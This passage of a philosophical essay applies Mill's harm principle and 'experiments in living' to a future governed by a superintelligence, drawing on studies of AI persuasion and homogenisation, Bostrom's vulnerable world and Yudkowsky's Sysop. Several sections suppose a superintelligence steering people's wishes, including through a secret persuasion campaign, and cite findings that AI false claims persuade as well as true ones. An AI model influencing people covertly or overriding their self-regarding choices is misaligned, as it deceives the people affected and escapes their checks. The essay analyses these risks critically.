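Several features that would make a division stable would also trap these victims. If defending a galaxy is much easier than attacking it, nobody can rescue them. A firewall that keeps strange ideas out of the valley would also keep out news of the abuse. Even without a firewall, a message from a distant galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, and a rescue party would take at least as long to reach the victims.

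Trade could help in some cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if improving the lives of digital minds costs little, the minority who care about them could pay everyone else to do it. But the victims would be safe only while somebody was willing to pay. Payment would also give people like Alice a reason to create more victims, just as paying to close one tyre pit encourages strangers to open others.

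A better arrangement would attach conditions to the original shares. Anyone receiving a galaxy would have to accept a ban on cruelty, and the machines sent to settle it would have to be unable to break that ban. Such conditions would take some control away from every owner, and majorities could abuse them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a majority might ban things it has little use for but a minority values highly. The conditions should therefore cover only serious harm to beings in the galaxy, so the man with the statues could keep them. Whoever hands out the galaxies would have to set the conditions before any ships leave, since it may be impossible to enforce new ones afterwards.

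## Experiments in living as a benefit to outsiders

Spillovers can benefit outsiders. For example, people can learn from a way of life just by seeing how it turns out for others. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill used this as a reason to leave people free to live in unusual ways.

### Two arguments in Mill's third chapter

Mill extended his case for free speech to conduct. Because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, he thought it useful to have different opinions and, for the same reason, "different experiments of living". Anyone willing to try a way of life at his own risk, without injuring others, should be free to find out what it is worth. Custom is some evidence of how to live, but the people who formed it may have had too narrow an experience, drawn the wrong lesson from it, or been unlike the person expected to follow it. Mill expected few experiments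 to improve on established practice, but he wanted to allow them widely so that in time people could see which ones did.

Mill addressed this argument to people who don't want liberty for themselves, telling them they "might possibly learn something" from those who use it. His other argument is that choosing for oneself is part of living well. Judgment and self-control develop only with use, and someone who does a thing because it is the custom "makes no choice". Mill granted that such a person might be "guided in some good path" and kept out of harm's way, but asked what that person would then be worth as a human being.

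Outsiders can learn as much from a person forced into an experiment in living as from a volunteer, so the argument from information gives no special weight to a person's choice. The argument from choice would hold even if nobody learned anything from her.

### How a life can test an idea of the good

Mill's own youth is the standard example of an experiment in living. Riley recounts in his guide to *On Liberty* that Mill's father, a follower of Bentham, began teaching his son Greek at about three and Latin at eight, and meant to make him a Benthamite reformer. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, realised that he would not, and became deeply depressed. He found no remedy in Bentham's theory. He recovered with the help of poetry and of friends who introduced him to Romantic ideas, and came to think that pleasures differ in quality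 as well as amount.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) treats this as a test that Bentham's idea of the good failed. In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024), Anderson explains that to pass, an idea of the good must give someone a way of understanding herself that she finds compelling, and must explain both her crisis and her recovery.

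One unhappy young man is weak evidence, and overwork might explain his crisis as well as Bentham does. The evidence is stronger when many people have tried more than one way of living. Mill held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both, which here means people who have moved between the valley and the town. None of them can complete both lives, since nobody can both live to 300 and die at eighty. Still, if half of those who left the valley later came back, the town would have some evidence about how the two lives compare.

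It also matters who interprets the results. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery, which all experimented with systems of free labour. By contesting the terms, the freed people gained more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them. A town doctor might record every death at eighty as a failure of the valley's experiment, while the family might see a complete life, so the town should hear from the family too.

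### Why people experiment too little

Suppose someone can try a new way of living that has a 5% chance of turning out to be worth 2 to each of 1,000 people, including her. If the trial costs her 1, she won't try it, because her own expected gain is only 0.1, even though the community's expected gain is 100. A payment of just over 0.9 would change her mind.

Trials in which the person running them loses little may not happen either. If that person loses only 0.05, each person would run the trial if nobody else would, but would prefer that someone else did. When all 1,000 decide at once and reason alike, there is about an even chance that nobody runs it.

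The total of 100 assumes that a good practice suits everybody. Mill thought people differ too much for one way of life to fit them all, just as one pair of boots would not. If a successful practice suits only 100 of the 1,000, the expected gain falls to 10. When people differ more, they learn less from one another's experiments, and each has more reason to look for a way of life that fits.

People can also stop learning because they copy one another. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed how this happens with an example in which 100 people choose between restaurants A and B, one after another. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be better, and each person also has a private hint. Of these hints, 99 favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that her hint favoured A, which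 cancels his own hint for B, so he falls back on the general odds and follows her. He would have gone to A whatever his own hint was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position as he was. The same is true of everyone after them, so all 100 end up at A.

Banerjee found that a society can do better if some people can't see what others have chosen. Suppose people choose in turn between two options, neither of which starts as the favourite. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and trusts it when the rest of the evidence is balanced. The crowd then settles on the worse option about 16% of the time. If the first 21 people chose without seeing one another's choices and everyone else followed their majority, that share would fall to under 3%.

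People who ignore the crowd therefore provide information, and Mill called the mere refusal to "bend the knee to custom" a service. But the valley has its own customs, and if most people who refuse life extension there are copying their neighbours, the town may learn little more from thousands of refusals than it did from the first few.

### Whether AI makes people more alike

People who all consult the same adviser can end up alike without watching one another. Several recent experiments have tested whether this happens with AI, mostly in writing. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write sales pitches for a camera, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike on 19 of 28 comparisons. Rewarding originality instead of quality made the AI-assisted pitches more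 varied on six of seven measures, though still less varied than pitches written without AI. The same change in reward made no clear difference to the stories.

The effect depends on what the AI contributes. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and scored how similar they were. A higher score means less variety:

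| Writers | No AI | AI suggests ideas | AI polishes the writer's own idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Polishing left the metaphors about as varied as before, although their explanations became more alike. Readers also rated individual writers as more creative when AI had supplied the ideas. Each writer thus has a reason to accept ideas that reduce variety overall, much as each person in the earlier example has a reason to leave experiments to others.

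Some of these effects are small. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) compared essays by 247 people. The average similarity of the essays' ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two assistants in different roles, though the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a much larger effect from an analysis of ideas for a new toy, in which 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas people produced alone. But in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people whose AI asked them questions finished with more varied ideas than they started with.

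Choosing what to follow, watch or read is closer to an experiment in living than writing metaphors is. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had AI agents choose among Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. A generic agent, which knew nothing about the user, favoured popular pages. A personalized agent, which had a profile of the user, did so less but kept to a narrower range of topics. In a second experiment, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts. Personalized agents made more distinctive choices than the people themselves, but again covered a narrower range than the generic agent did. Personalized advice might therefore keep people different from one another while making each of them less likely to try anything new.

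*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with models from three families temporarily shifted people's values in the same average direction, towards personal concerns. The advice these people wrote did not become detectably more alike, so comparing only their texts would not have revealed the change.

Most studies of this kind cover single sessions or limited samples, as *Technohybridism* (2026) points out, and none shows how decades of advice would change the way people live. But *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that more varied agents help preserve variety when a whole population uses AI, which suggests that we should worry most about a single superintelligence advising everyone. It could perhaps preserve variety by asking more questions or giving people different suggestions, and the valley would still be useful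 for checking whether that worked. Researchers can measure AI's effect on people's ideas only because some participants work without it, and people in the valley might one day be the only ones who still do.

### What the argument would justify

If benefits to others count as spillovers, an experiment in living is no longer a private matter. A wider body could subsidize the experiment, which seems harmless as long as people can decline the money. The body might also force someone to run it. Someone forced to run the trial that costs 1 expects to lose 0.9, while the other 999 people expect to gain 99.9 between them. Mill's harm principle rules out such compulsion, since declining to run an experiment harms nobody, but the argument from information does not rule it out.

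The experiments that would teach outsiders the most would give their subjects the least freedom. Adults who stay in the valley are mostly people whom it suits, so their contentment is weak evidence of how anyone else would fare there. A researcher who cared only about knowledge would assign babies to the valley or the town at random. Mill's education was an experiment that his father ran on a child who couldn't refuse. Schliesser describes a larger one at New Lanark, the Scottish mill village where the industrialist Robert Owen housed, schooled and drilled his workers according to his own principles. Owen called it an experiment, and it made him a lot of money. Only the argument from choice explains why his later communities, which people joined voluntarily, were a better way to test his ideas.

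The argument from information also supports protecting a zone only if outsiders can learn something from it, and they would learn little from the valley. People farmed, burned wood and died by eighty or so for thousands of years before anyone could do otherwise. Outsiders would learn even less from a hundredth valley of the same kind.

Outsiders may still learn something from the valley. Its people would be among the first to live this way after turning down a real alternative, and outsiders could find out how many regret it at seventy-nine. Mill thought that we usually first notice our own faults by seeing how other people differ from us. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, whom Schliesser also discusses, adds that experiments can show why existing arrangements work, so the town might learn from the valley to value its own medicine. A community can also test things that no individual can. According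 to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015), Mill's economics left room for trying out alternatives to private property before reaching a firm conclusion about them.

The valley might be most valuable as a comparison. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will reveal a flaw in modern life, and that correcting the flaw would be worth 1 unit to each of 8 billion people. The expected benefit is 8 million units, or 800 per valley resident. That gives outsiders a strong reason to keep the valley going, but also a reason to deny life extension to the 3,000 residents who want it, because treating them would spoil the comparison. Residents would therefore be unwise to justify their freedom by how useful they are to others.

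### If a superintelligence could predict the result

A superintelligence might be able to work out how an experiment would go without anyone living through it. That would greatly weaken the argument from information, though perhaps less than it seems.

Suppose its forecasts are right 90% of the time. Of 1,000 possible practices, 50 would succeed and 950 would fail. It wrongly rejects 5 of the successes and correctly rejects 855 of the failures, so a rejected practice has about a 0.6% chance of success. Success is worth 2,000 to a community of 1,000, so testing a rejected practice is worth about 12 and costs 1. Such tests stop being worthwhile only when the forecasts are about 99% accurate, and that threshold is higher if more people could use the result.

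Accurate predictions also need data from real lives. Dong and Yakura had AI models imitate the writers in their study, using each participant's age, education, first language and other details. The best simulation produced only 75.3% as much variety as people writing without AI. Those models were weaker than today's best, and a superintelligence might close the gap. But it would have the least data when a way of life was new, and if everyone took its advice, it would be learning mostly from people it had already influenced. This defence works best for unfamiliar ways of life. It is weaker for the valley, because a superintelligence could probably predict a farming village quite well from the historical record.

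A simulation detailed enough to replace a real experiment might also contain people who can suffer, and running it would then mean carrying out the experiment on people who never agreed to it.

How a community changes its mind is also evidence. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues that when people change their norms through learning or discovery, we have some reason to think the change is progress. If the valley took up life extension after watching the town for a century, its decision would be evidence in favour of the treatment. A superintelligence that predicted this decision and imposed the treatment now would leave us with only the prediction as evidence.

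Mill's argument from choice doesn't depend on information, so perfect forecasts would not weaken it. It applies imperfectly to the valley, because by Mill's standard a farmer who refuses treatment only because her grandmother did has made no choice. But Mill also allowed for "an intelligent following of custom". A farmer who has heard the case for treatment and still refuses has chosen her life more fully than her grandmother, who had no alternative, and perhaps more fully than a townsman who does whatever his AI suggests.

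Mill allowed an exceptionally gifted person only the "freedom to point out the way" to others, because the power to compel them would corrupt him and be inconsistent with their freedom and development. The first reason might not apply to a machine, but the second applies to a superintelligence even if it is right about where the way leads.

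## Whether any choice stays self-regarding under a superintelligence

When critics objected that nobody is isolated, Mill conceded that private conduct has diffuse effects on society but argued that society could bear them. The people he was writing about could neither foresee nor prevent most of those effects. A superintelligence might do both. It would also influence what people want, and the technology it made cheap might let one household kill millions. Each change supports an argument that no choice would still concern only the chooser, which would leave a protected zone empty.

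### Effects that nobody could trace before

A farmer leaves for market ten minutes late. The delay changes who meets whom on the road, and forty years later a stranger dies in an accident that would not otherwise have happened. Nobody today would blame the farmer, partly because nobody could have foreseen the death. As far as anyone could tell, leaving late was as likely to save a stranger as to kill one, so the two possibilities cancelled out, but a superintelligence might be able to predict which would happen.

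This is awkward for Mill, whose wider test allows interference when there is a definite risk of damage. Good enough forecasts turn vague risks into definite ones, so if we left out remote effects only because we couldn't predict them, the protected zone would shrink as forecasts improved.

A boundary rule leaves out most effects because of the kind of effect they are, not because they are hard to detect. Anyone can see that the man who refuses life extension loses the clinic a sale and disgusts some outsiders. Measuring the disgust more precisely wouldn't turn it into harm. The same goes for most effects that depend on another adult's free decision. If the superintelligence predicts that a townsman will read about the valley and give up his own treatment, the townsman is still making that choice himself.

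The road accident is harder, because the stranger is dead and made no choice that explains the death. It is hard to put a death on a list of effects that don't count as harm. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, call the general difficulty a "scope problem": how to restrict what counts as harm enough to protect liberty without leaving out things that plainly are harms.

A system that can trace the accident back to the farmer's cart can probably also prevent it in other ways, such as warning the stranger on the day or getting someone to mend the brakes. If changing the farmer's departure were the only way to prevent the accident, asking him to leave on time would be reasonable, since Mill would compel people to make small efforts to save a life. But almost every movement a person makes might have remote effects of this sort, and a farmer who received a thousand trivial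 requests a day would have no life of his own. A boundary rule would therefore need to limit the total burden of such requests as well as the burden of each one.

### Whatever happens, it could have stopped

If a superintelligence can prevent almost anything, whatever happens in the valley happens with its permission. It could have treated the man while he slept. By this argument, his death was its decision, and the valley's people make only the choices it approves.

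Formal work on causation supports the first step. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a definition under which a failure to act can be a cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. The superintelligence's restraint is therefore one cause of the man's death. But they count it as harm only if it also left him below some default level of wellbeing. Joseph Raz, whom Tahzib quotes in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, similarly held that an omission harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they should be. On Raz's view, the superintelligence harmed the man only if it owed him the treatment he had refused, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

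Permitting something also differs from choosing it. If the man had wanted the treatment, he would have had it, so the outcome depended on his wish. A government that could ban a religion but doesn't has not chosen anyone's faith. A commenter on Yudkowsky's blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* rejects the idea that choosing not to control people is a form of control, comparing it to calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

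The reply works only if the permission is real. Suppose the superintelligence lets people refuse treatment but would step in if more than 8,000 of them did. If only 7,000 refuse, it doesn't interfere, but they are free only as long as their choices suit it. A protected zone needs a commitment not to interfere, whatever people choose. The distinction also doesn't excuse a superintelligence that stands by while a man torments a digital mind in his cellar, because the victim didn't choose the torment.

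Another difficulty is that the superintelligence can foresee the results of its own decisions. Suppose it knows that 4,000 people will refuse treatment if it builds a clinic in the valley, and 7,000 will if it builds the clinic in the town. It can also predict the result of building no clinic. It forces nobody, but whatever it decides will determine how many people refuse.

### Wishes that a superintelligence helped to form

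People's actual wishes seem a poor limit on a superintelligence that helped to produce them. Protecting those wishes could even make matters worse, because a superintelligence that must respect refusals but thinks treatment would be better has a reason to influence people until they stop refusing.

AI systems far short of superintelligence can already change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

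The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. In a later experiment, AI raised about three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were very bad at telling when their partner had made things up.

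When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The loss may be smaller after one month, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained. A single chat therefore does little lasting damage to anyone's independence, but a superintelligence could talk to people every day. It could also influence people in the valley who never speak to it, through what their children see in the town and what things cost there.

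Still, outside influences shape every wish. A farmer who refuses treatment may have got the idea from her grandmother. If outside influence disqualified a wish, nobody's wishes would count, and neither would idealized ones, since a machine constructs them. It makes more sense to judge the influence by whether it is open and what it aims at. The test of openness is whether it would still work if she knew about it. The test of its aim is whether the superintelligence would have told her the same facts if it had expected them to push her the other way.

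*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) comes close to testing openness. Across two studies, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that AI systems can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. In the second study, also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect.

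Roughly half of the AI's influence thus survived when people knew what its aim might be. Labels seem to reduce influence less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Knowing what a speaker wants may protect people better than knowing that it is a machine. Openness isn't enough, though, because the influence that survives could come from good reasons or from false claims that people failed to spot, so the aim matters too.

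These standards also apply to the clinic. The superintelligence could publish both forecasts and let the valley choose the site, or it could pick the site with the shortest journeys and ignore how many people would refuse. Either way, it would affect people's wishes without selecting the ones it preferred. A secret campaign that led the same number of people to accept treatment would fail both standards. The weak point is that somebody has to be able to check what a superintelligence is aiming at.

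### Households that could do mass harm

Technology could also make what people do in private dangerous to everyone. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. A government might close its physics departments, but the secret would get out, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world.

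Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

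He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. At one in a million, there is only about a 1% chance that the valley contains such a person. But a world of 8 billion people could be divided into 800,000 communities of that size, with about 8,000 such people among them. What anyone does in a shed then concerns everybody, because the shed might contain a bomb.

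The most drastic remedy Bostrom describes is a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything they record to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output.

A much milder response is to restrict the dangerous capability without restricting anything else. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. Some laboratories could also check the backgrounds of their staff. The valley has no laboratories, so these rules would hardly affect it, and its people could go on refusing treatment and burning wood.

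This also works for some dangers that involve no malice. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small part of their income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people. A government could ban that one action without supervising anything else people do.

Bostrom warns that restricting access to a weapon's ingredients fails when they are as common as glass and metal. Somebody would then have to watch what people do with them. An inspector who looks only for weapons, and forgets everything else, takes away people's privacy but doesn't decide how they live. People in a zone might hate being watched, but they would have a weak case for an exemption if a weapon built in one shed could destroy a city.

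How often such measures are justified depends on how real the danger is. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that extreme cases lead to bad policy. Past data offer only limited reassurance about inventions that don't exist yet, but Hanson's worry about extreme cases is a good reason to tie each restriction to a specific capability. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to control the valley could say that its sheds might one day be dangerous.

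### Worse off than what?

Several of these replies depend on what someone would otherwise have had, which is much harder to determine under a superintelligence. Suppose a valley farmer keeps a field that the superintelligence's default plan would have turned into a reservoir for the town. On some scale of wellbeing, a woman in the town was at 40 before AI. She ends up at 60, but would have been at 70 with the reservoir.

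| Baseline | Level | The woman at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Her life before AI | 40 | Better off by 20 |
| The AI's default plan | 70 | Worse off by 10 |
| What she is entitled to, if that excludes the field | 60 | Neither |

Measuring from her life before AI is far too lenient. The farmer could burn down her barn, taking her from 60 to 45, and she would still be better off than she was before AI, at 40. He would be getting credit for progress he had nothing to do with. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends before-and-after comparisons, but the sensible "before" here is the moment before the farmer's decision. If she was at 60 then, keeping the field did her no harm, while burning the barn would leave her worse off by 15.

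Others define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition, and proposes measuring harm against a specific default action or policy. If the default is the superintelligence's plan, the farmer has harmed the woman by 10. But that plan uses his field, so making it the default assumes he had no right to keep the field.

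The baseline also moves whenever the plan changes. If the superintelligence finds a way to bring the woman to 90, the same refusal harms her by 30, although the farmer has done nothing different. A superintelligence could then bring the whole valley under its authority just by making better plans for the valley's land.

The default plan can also be too lenient. If the plan had been to demolish the woman's barn the next day, the farmer who burned it could say that he left her no worse off. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. The refugees would have died anyway, but most people would say that the drone harmed them.

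Beckers and colleagues also describe a dispute much like the one over the field. A hospital uses an AI system that is more accurate overall than doctors at reading brain scans, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human doctor would have found. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues think a strength of their definition is that it shows such disputes are about the default. The definition doesn't settle which default is right.

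According to Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks we can say only that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative would and better off than another. Eggleston rejects this and defends the ordinary claim that some acts simply harm people. Norcross's view describes the woman's situation accurately enough, but we can't apply a boundary rule without deciding whether an act harms someone.

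Raz's comparison with what the woman should have had gives the most sensible answers here. If she has no claim to the field, being at 60 doesn't put her below what she is due, but the farmer burning her barn does. Like Feinberg's account of harm, this requires a prior view of people's rights. Nozick's baseline, a world in which things stayed unowned, relies less on such a view but protects the valley much less. Someone still has to decide what the woman is due, and it should not be whoever writes the default plan.

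### How a superintelligence could shrink spillovers

The same abilities could make more choices self-regarding. Suppose the valley's smoke still costs the town 80 a year. The superintelligence puts a filter along the ridge that removes 95% of the smoke, which reduces the cost to 4, and pays the town that 4. The valley can burn as much wood as before, and nobody outside has a reason to object. Because the filter is on the ridge rather than in people's homes, it works even for people who refuse to use machines.

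Separation can work where filtering can't. Two communities that keep each other awake could move a few miles apart, or a superintelligence might cancel the noise at the border. Many old conflicts over private conduct would also be much less serious if everyone had enough. Mill's spendthrift would do much less damage if his children had a guaranteed income and his creditors had insurance. A man who ruined his health would be far less of a burden if medical care were almost free.

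A superintelligence could find more spillovers than anyone can now, but it could also remove many of them. For ordinary physical effects, such as smoke, noise and disease, it may well remove more than it adds to the list. It is much less likely to help two religious groups that want the same hill, or a sister who loses her brother, because no payment replaces him. And it can't separate a child from the effects of her parents' decision to refuse her treatment.

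The valley would also depend on whoever runs the filter. If the operator switched it off, the fires would immediately become other-regarding, even though the valley had changed nothing. An operator could use that threat to make people accept AI advice. The boundary rule should therefore not count smoke against the valley when someone withholds a nearly free filter to pressure the valley.

### The Sysop Scenario

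Two of Yudkowsky's designs suggest how a superintelligence could have this much power and still leave people alone. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a Sysop Scenario, in which a single AI serves as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Yudkowsky contrasts this with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where huge numbers of minds live in independent communities called polises.

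Yudkowsky saw two problems with independent communities. If many AIs each founded one, one of those AIs would eventually be an aggressor. For example, if each new AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one would be 63% among the first 100 and 95% among the first 300. Perfect defences would stop the aggressors but, as with the distant galaxies, would also trap the victims of any community that tortured the minds it created.

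Under the Sysop, people could do whatever they liked with the matter they controlled, with some exceptions. Anyone who tried to turn that matter into a laser aimed at your house, or to create a mind and abuse it, would get an error message. Yudkowsky thought each person might receive an equal share of the Solar System. Anyone who preferred to remain an ordinary human could stay on Earth, where the Sysop would watch unobtrusively for the same abuses.

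This would suit the valley well. It also fits the distinction between permitting and choosing, because the Sysop steps in when someone attacks or abuses another mind, whatever it thinks of how people otherwise live. But a laser aimed at a house is an easy case. The scenario doesn't settle whether lighting a wood fire upwind of a town, or keeping a field out of a reservoir, should produce an error message.

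Everyone would also depend on one system. Yudkowsky treated the scenario as a prediction about what would work best and accepted that it could be wrong. If no single entity could be trusted with so much power, he thought a well-designed AI would favour independent civilizations instead.

### A small set of background rules

In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that humanity's extrapolated volition should choose a few universal background rules and not "optimize every detail of individual lives". These rules would work like laws of nature, not legal regulations. One such rule today is that people age, weaken and die. The new rules should be few enough for people to learn them all, and clear enough for them to predict what will happen and act on it.

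People would then decide how to live in a world they understood. A superintelligence limited to a few public rules would also have less room to shape particular people's wishes than one that adjusts everything around them. It could still foresee how each rule would affect what people want, as with the clinic, so the rules would have to meet the same standards of openness and aim.

Yudkowsky's example of a rule he would change is the one about ageing, and the valley's way of life could depend on how the new rule is worded. If the rule were that nobody ages, the residents would have no life extension left to refuse, and their way of life would end even though nobody had forced treatment on them. If the rule were that anyone who asks stops ageing, the valley could go on as before. Both rules are short and easy to learn, so simplicity alone doesn't protect a zone.

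Yudkowsky left both these rules and the right Rovner asked for out of the AI's initial design. He thought the rules were complicated guesses about how to reach an end, and that it would be harder to remove rules built in at the start than to add them later. People in the valley would therefore start with no guarantee and would have to hope that humanity's extrapolated volition chose rules with room for refusal.

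In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky went further and imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it. He added that this was only his own idea and that he shouldn't program it in. Once the superintelligence had vanished, it could no longer overrule the valley or influence its wishes. But it also couldn't correct a badly worded rule or maintain the filter on the ridge, so people would need to be confident they could do both themselves before it left.

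## Who decides what counts as harm

Two people can accept a rule against harming others and still disagree about whether the valley is breaking it. Riley's *One Very Simple Principle* (1991) quotes the philosopher John Gray, who thought this a fatal objection to Mill. Gray argued that people's ideas of harm vary with their moral outlook, so a principle that depends on judgements about harm can't settle disputes between people whose outlooks differ.

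Gray added that the harm principle would be incomplete even if everyone agreed on a definition of harm. Society would still have to decide how much liberty to give up for how much protection. Gray argued that if general utility settles that question, there is no room for a rule without exceptions.

Riley defines harm as perceptible damage, and he treats distress as at best evidence of it. A townsman who lies awake coughing is distressed because the smoke has damaged him. The stranger who grieves over a death in the valley shows only what she thinks about it. In Riley's view, a real victim suffers consequences, such as injury or financial loss, that don't depend solely on his own attitudes. This suggests testing a complaint by imagining that the person stops minding. The townsman's lungs would be no better, but the stranger would have nothing left to complain about. Someone who admires the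 valley and someone who despises it could get the same answer from this test.

Riley applies his definition more strictly than Hart, who excluded distress at merely knowing that others do something but allowed protection from shocking public displays. Riley doesn't see why the location should matter. On his view, a funeral pyre in the town's main square harms nobody if it does no damage. Many people who want to leave the valley alone would find that hard to accept.

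This test answers part of Gray's objection, because it turns many disputes about harm into disputes about facts. But it counts only perceptible damage, and a priest who believes heresy endangers his neighbours' souls has no reason to accept that limit, since he thinks heresy does the worst damage there is. The test also doesn't settle who can be damaged. Two people might agree on every observable fact about a digital mind and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

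Gray's alternative was to preserve inherited liberal practices without appealing to a universal principle. Riley objects that this is little more than conservatism, because without a principle we can't tell which inherited practices are liberal. Gray's approach would be even less useful to a superintelligence, because there are no inherited practices for dividing galaxies.

### Idealized judgement, public opinion or a fixed text

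If people can't agree on what harm is, someone has to decide. A superintelligence could work out what humanity would count as harm if it were wiser. Yudkowsky wanted to include this moral growth because people once thought slavery was normal, and may be doing something now that their descendants will call a crime against humanity. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If schooling could turn out to be a crime, so could almost anything the valley does, and its people could never know which of their choices would still be protected next year.

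Current public opinion would be easier to predict, but a majority that dislikes the valley could call its dislike harm, much as the temperance society Mill criticized did with drinking.

A text written in advance would stop both of these, but its mistakes would last. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had settled whether black people were people, instead of leaving it to each state's white voters. If those voters had written a permanent definition of harm, it might have put slavery inside a protected zone.

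Yudkowsky also thought that any short list of principles would leave out most of what people care about. If human psychology has hundreds of drives and the list captures ten, an AI that follows the list will override the rest. This is a strong objection to a list of goals, but a weaker one to a text that only sets out where a superintelligence must not interfere. Such a text could still leave out victims.

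A text that people can amend is a compromise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's rules for its models to a constitution supplemented by case law. OpenAI argues that published rules help people coordinate even when they disagree, and that changes to the rules have to be explicit. It also doubts that a more intelligent model could do without such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which ethical trade-offs to make.

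People in the valley would then want to know who can amend the text. One possible rule is that an ordinary vote can enlarge a zone, but shrinking it requires the actual consent of the people whose choices it protects. This would protect the valley, but it would also have let slaveholders block abolition. The rule therefore needs an exception for victims whom nobody had recognised when the zone was set up. People would still argue about who counts as a victim, but outsiders could no longer shrink the zone just by finding a new reason to be upset by the valley.

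### Why Yudkowsky started with a collective

Yudkowsky thought a system in which each person's extrapolated wishes govern their own life might be a sensible eventual outcome but a bad starting point. Such a system needs rules about where each person's domain ends and how different people's wishes interact. No individual's wishes could change those rules, so the programmers would have to get them exactly right on the first attempt. He called this a "one-way hatch", since a collective system could later switch to individual rule but an individual system could never switch back.

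Another of his reasons was that someone has to define an individual, and a collective of today's humans could later decide to include chimpanzees. He also thought people might be happier in a world where others can sometimes affect them without their consent, which he considered a deep part of human life. Finally, he asked whether readers were sure they didn't want a tyranny of the 95% majority. He expected that majority to make sure infants grew into human adults.

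Yudkowsky admitted that he might be in the other 5%, whose personal philosophies would lead them to pure libertarianism. In that case he would have thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He was prepared to accept this, partly because it was better than being dead, and partly because he saw it as no different from any other moral question on which he might end up in a minority.

### The view from the 5%

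In a world of 8 billion people, 5% is 400 million. They could reasonably reply that the subject of the vote matters a great deal, since a valley farmer outvoted over life extension loses control of her own body, while someone outvoted over a distant galaxy loses some influence over it.

They could also say that the hatch isn't entirely one-way. Under individual rule, the 95% could still form a collective by each agreeing to join it. They would lack power only over adults who refused to join, which is the power the 5% fear. Yudkowsky's argument works better for infants, who can't consent, and for the rules about who counts as an individual, which no group of volunteers could change.

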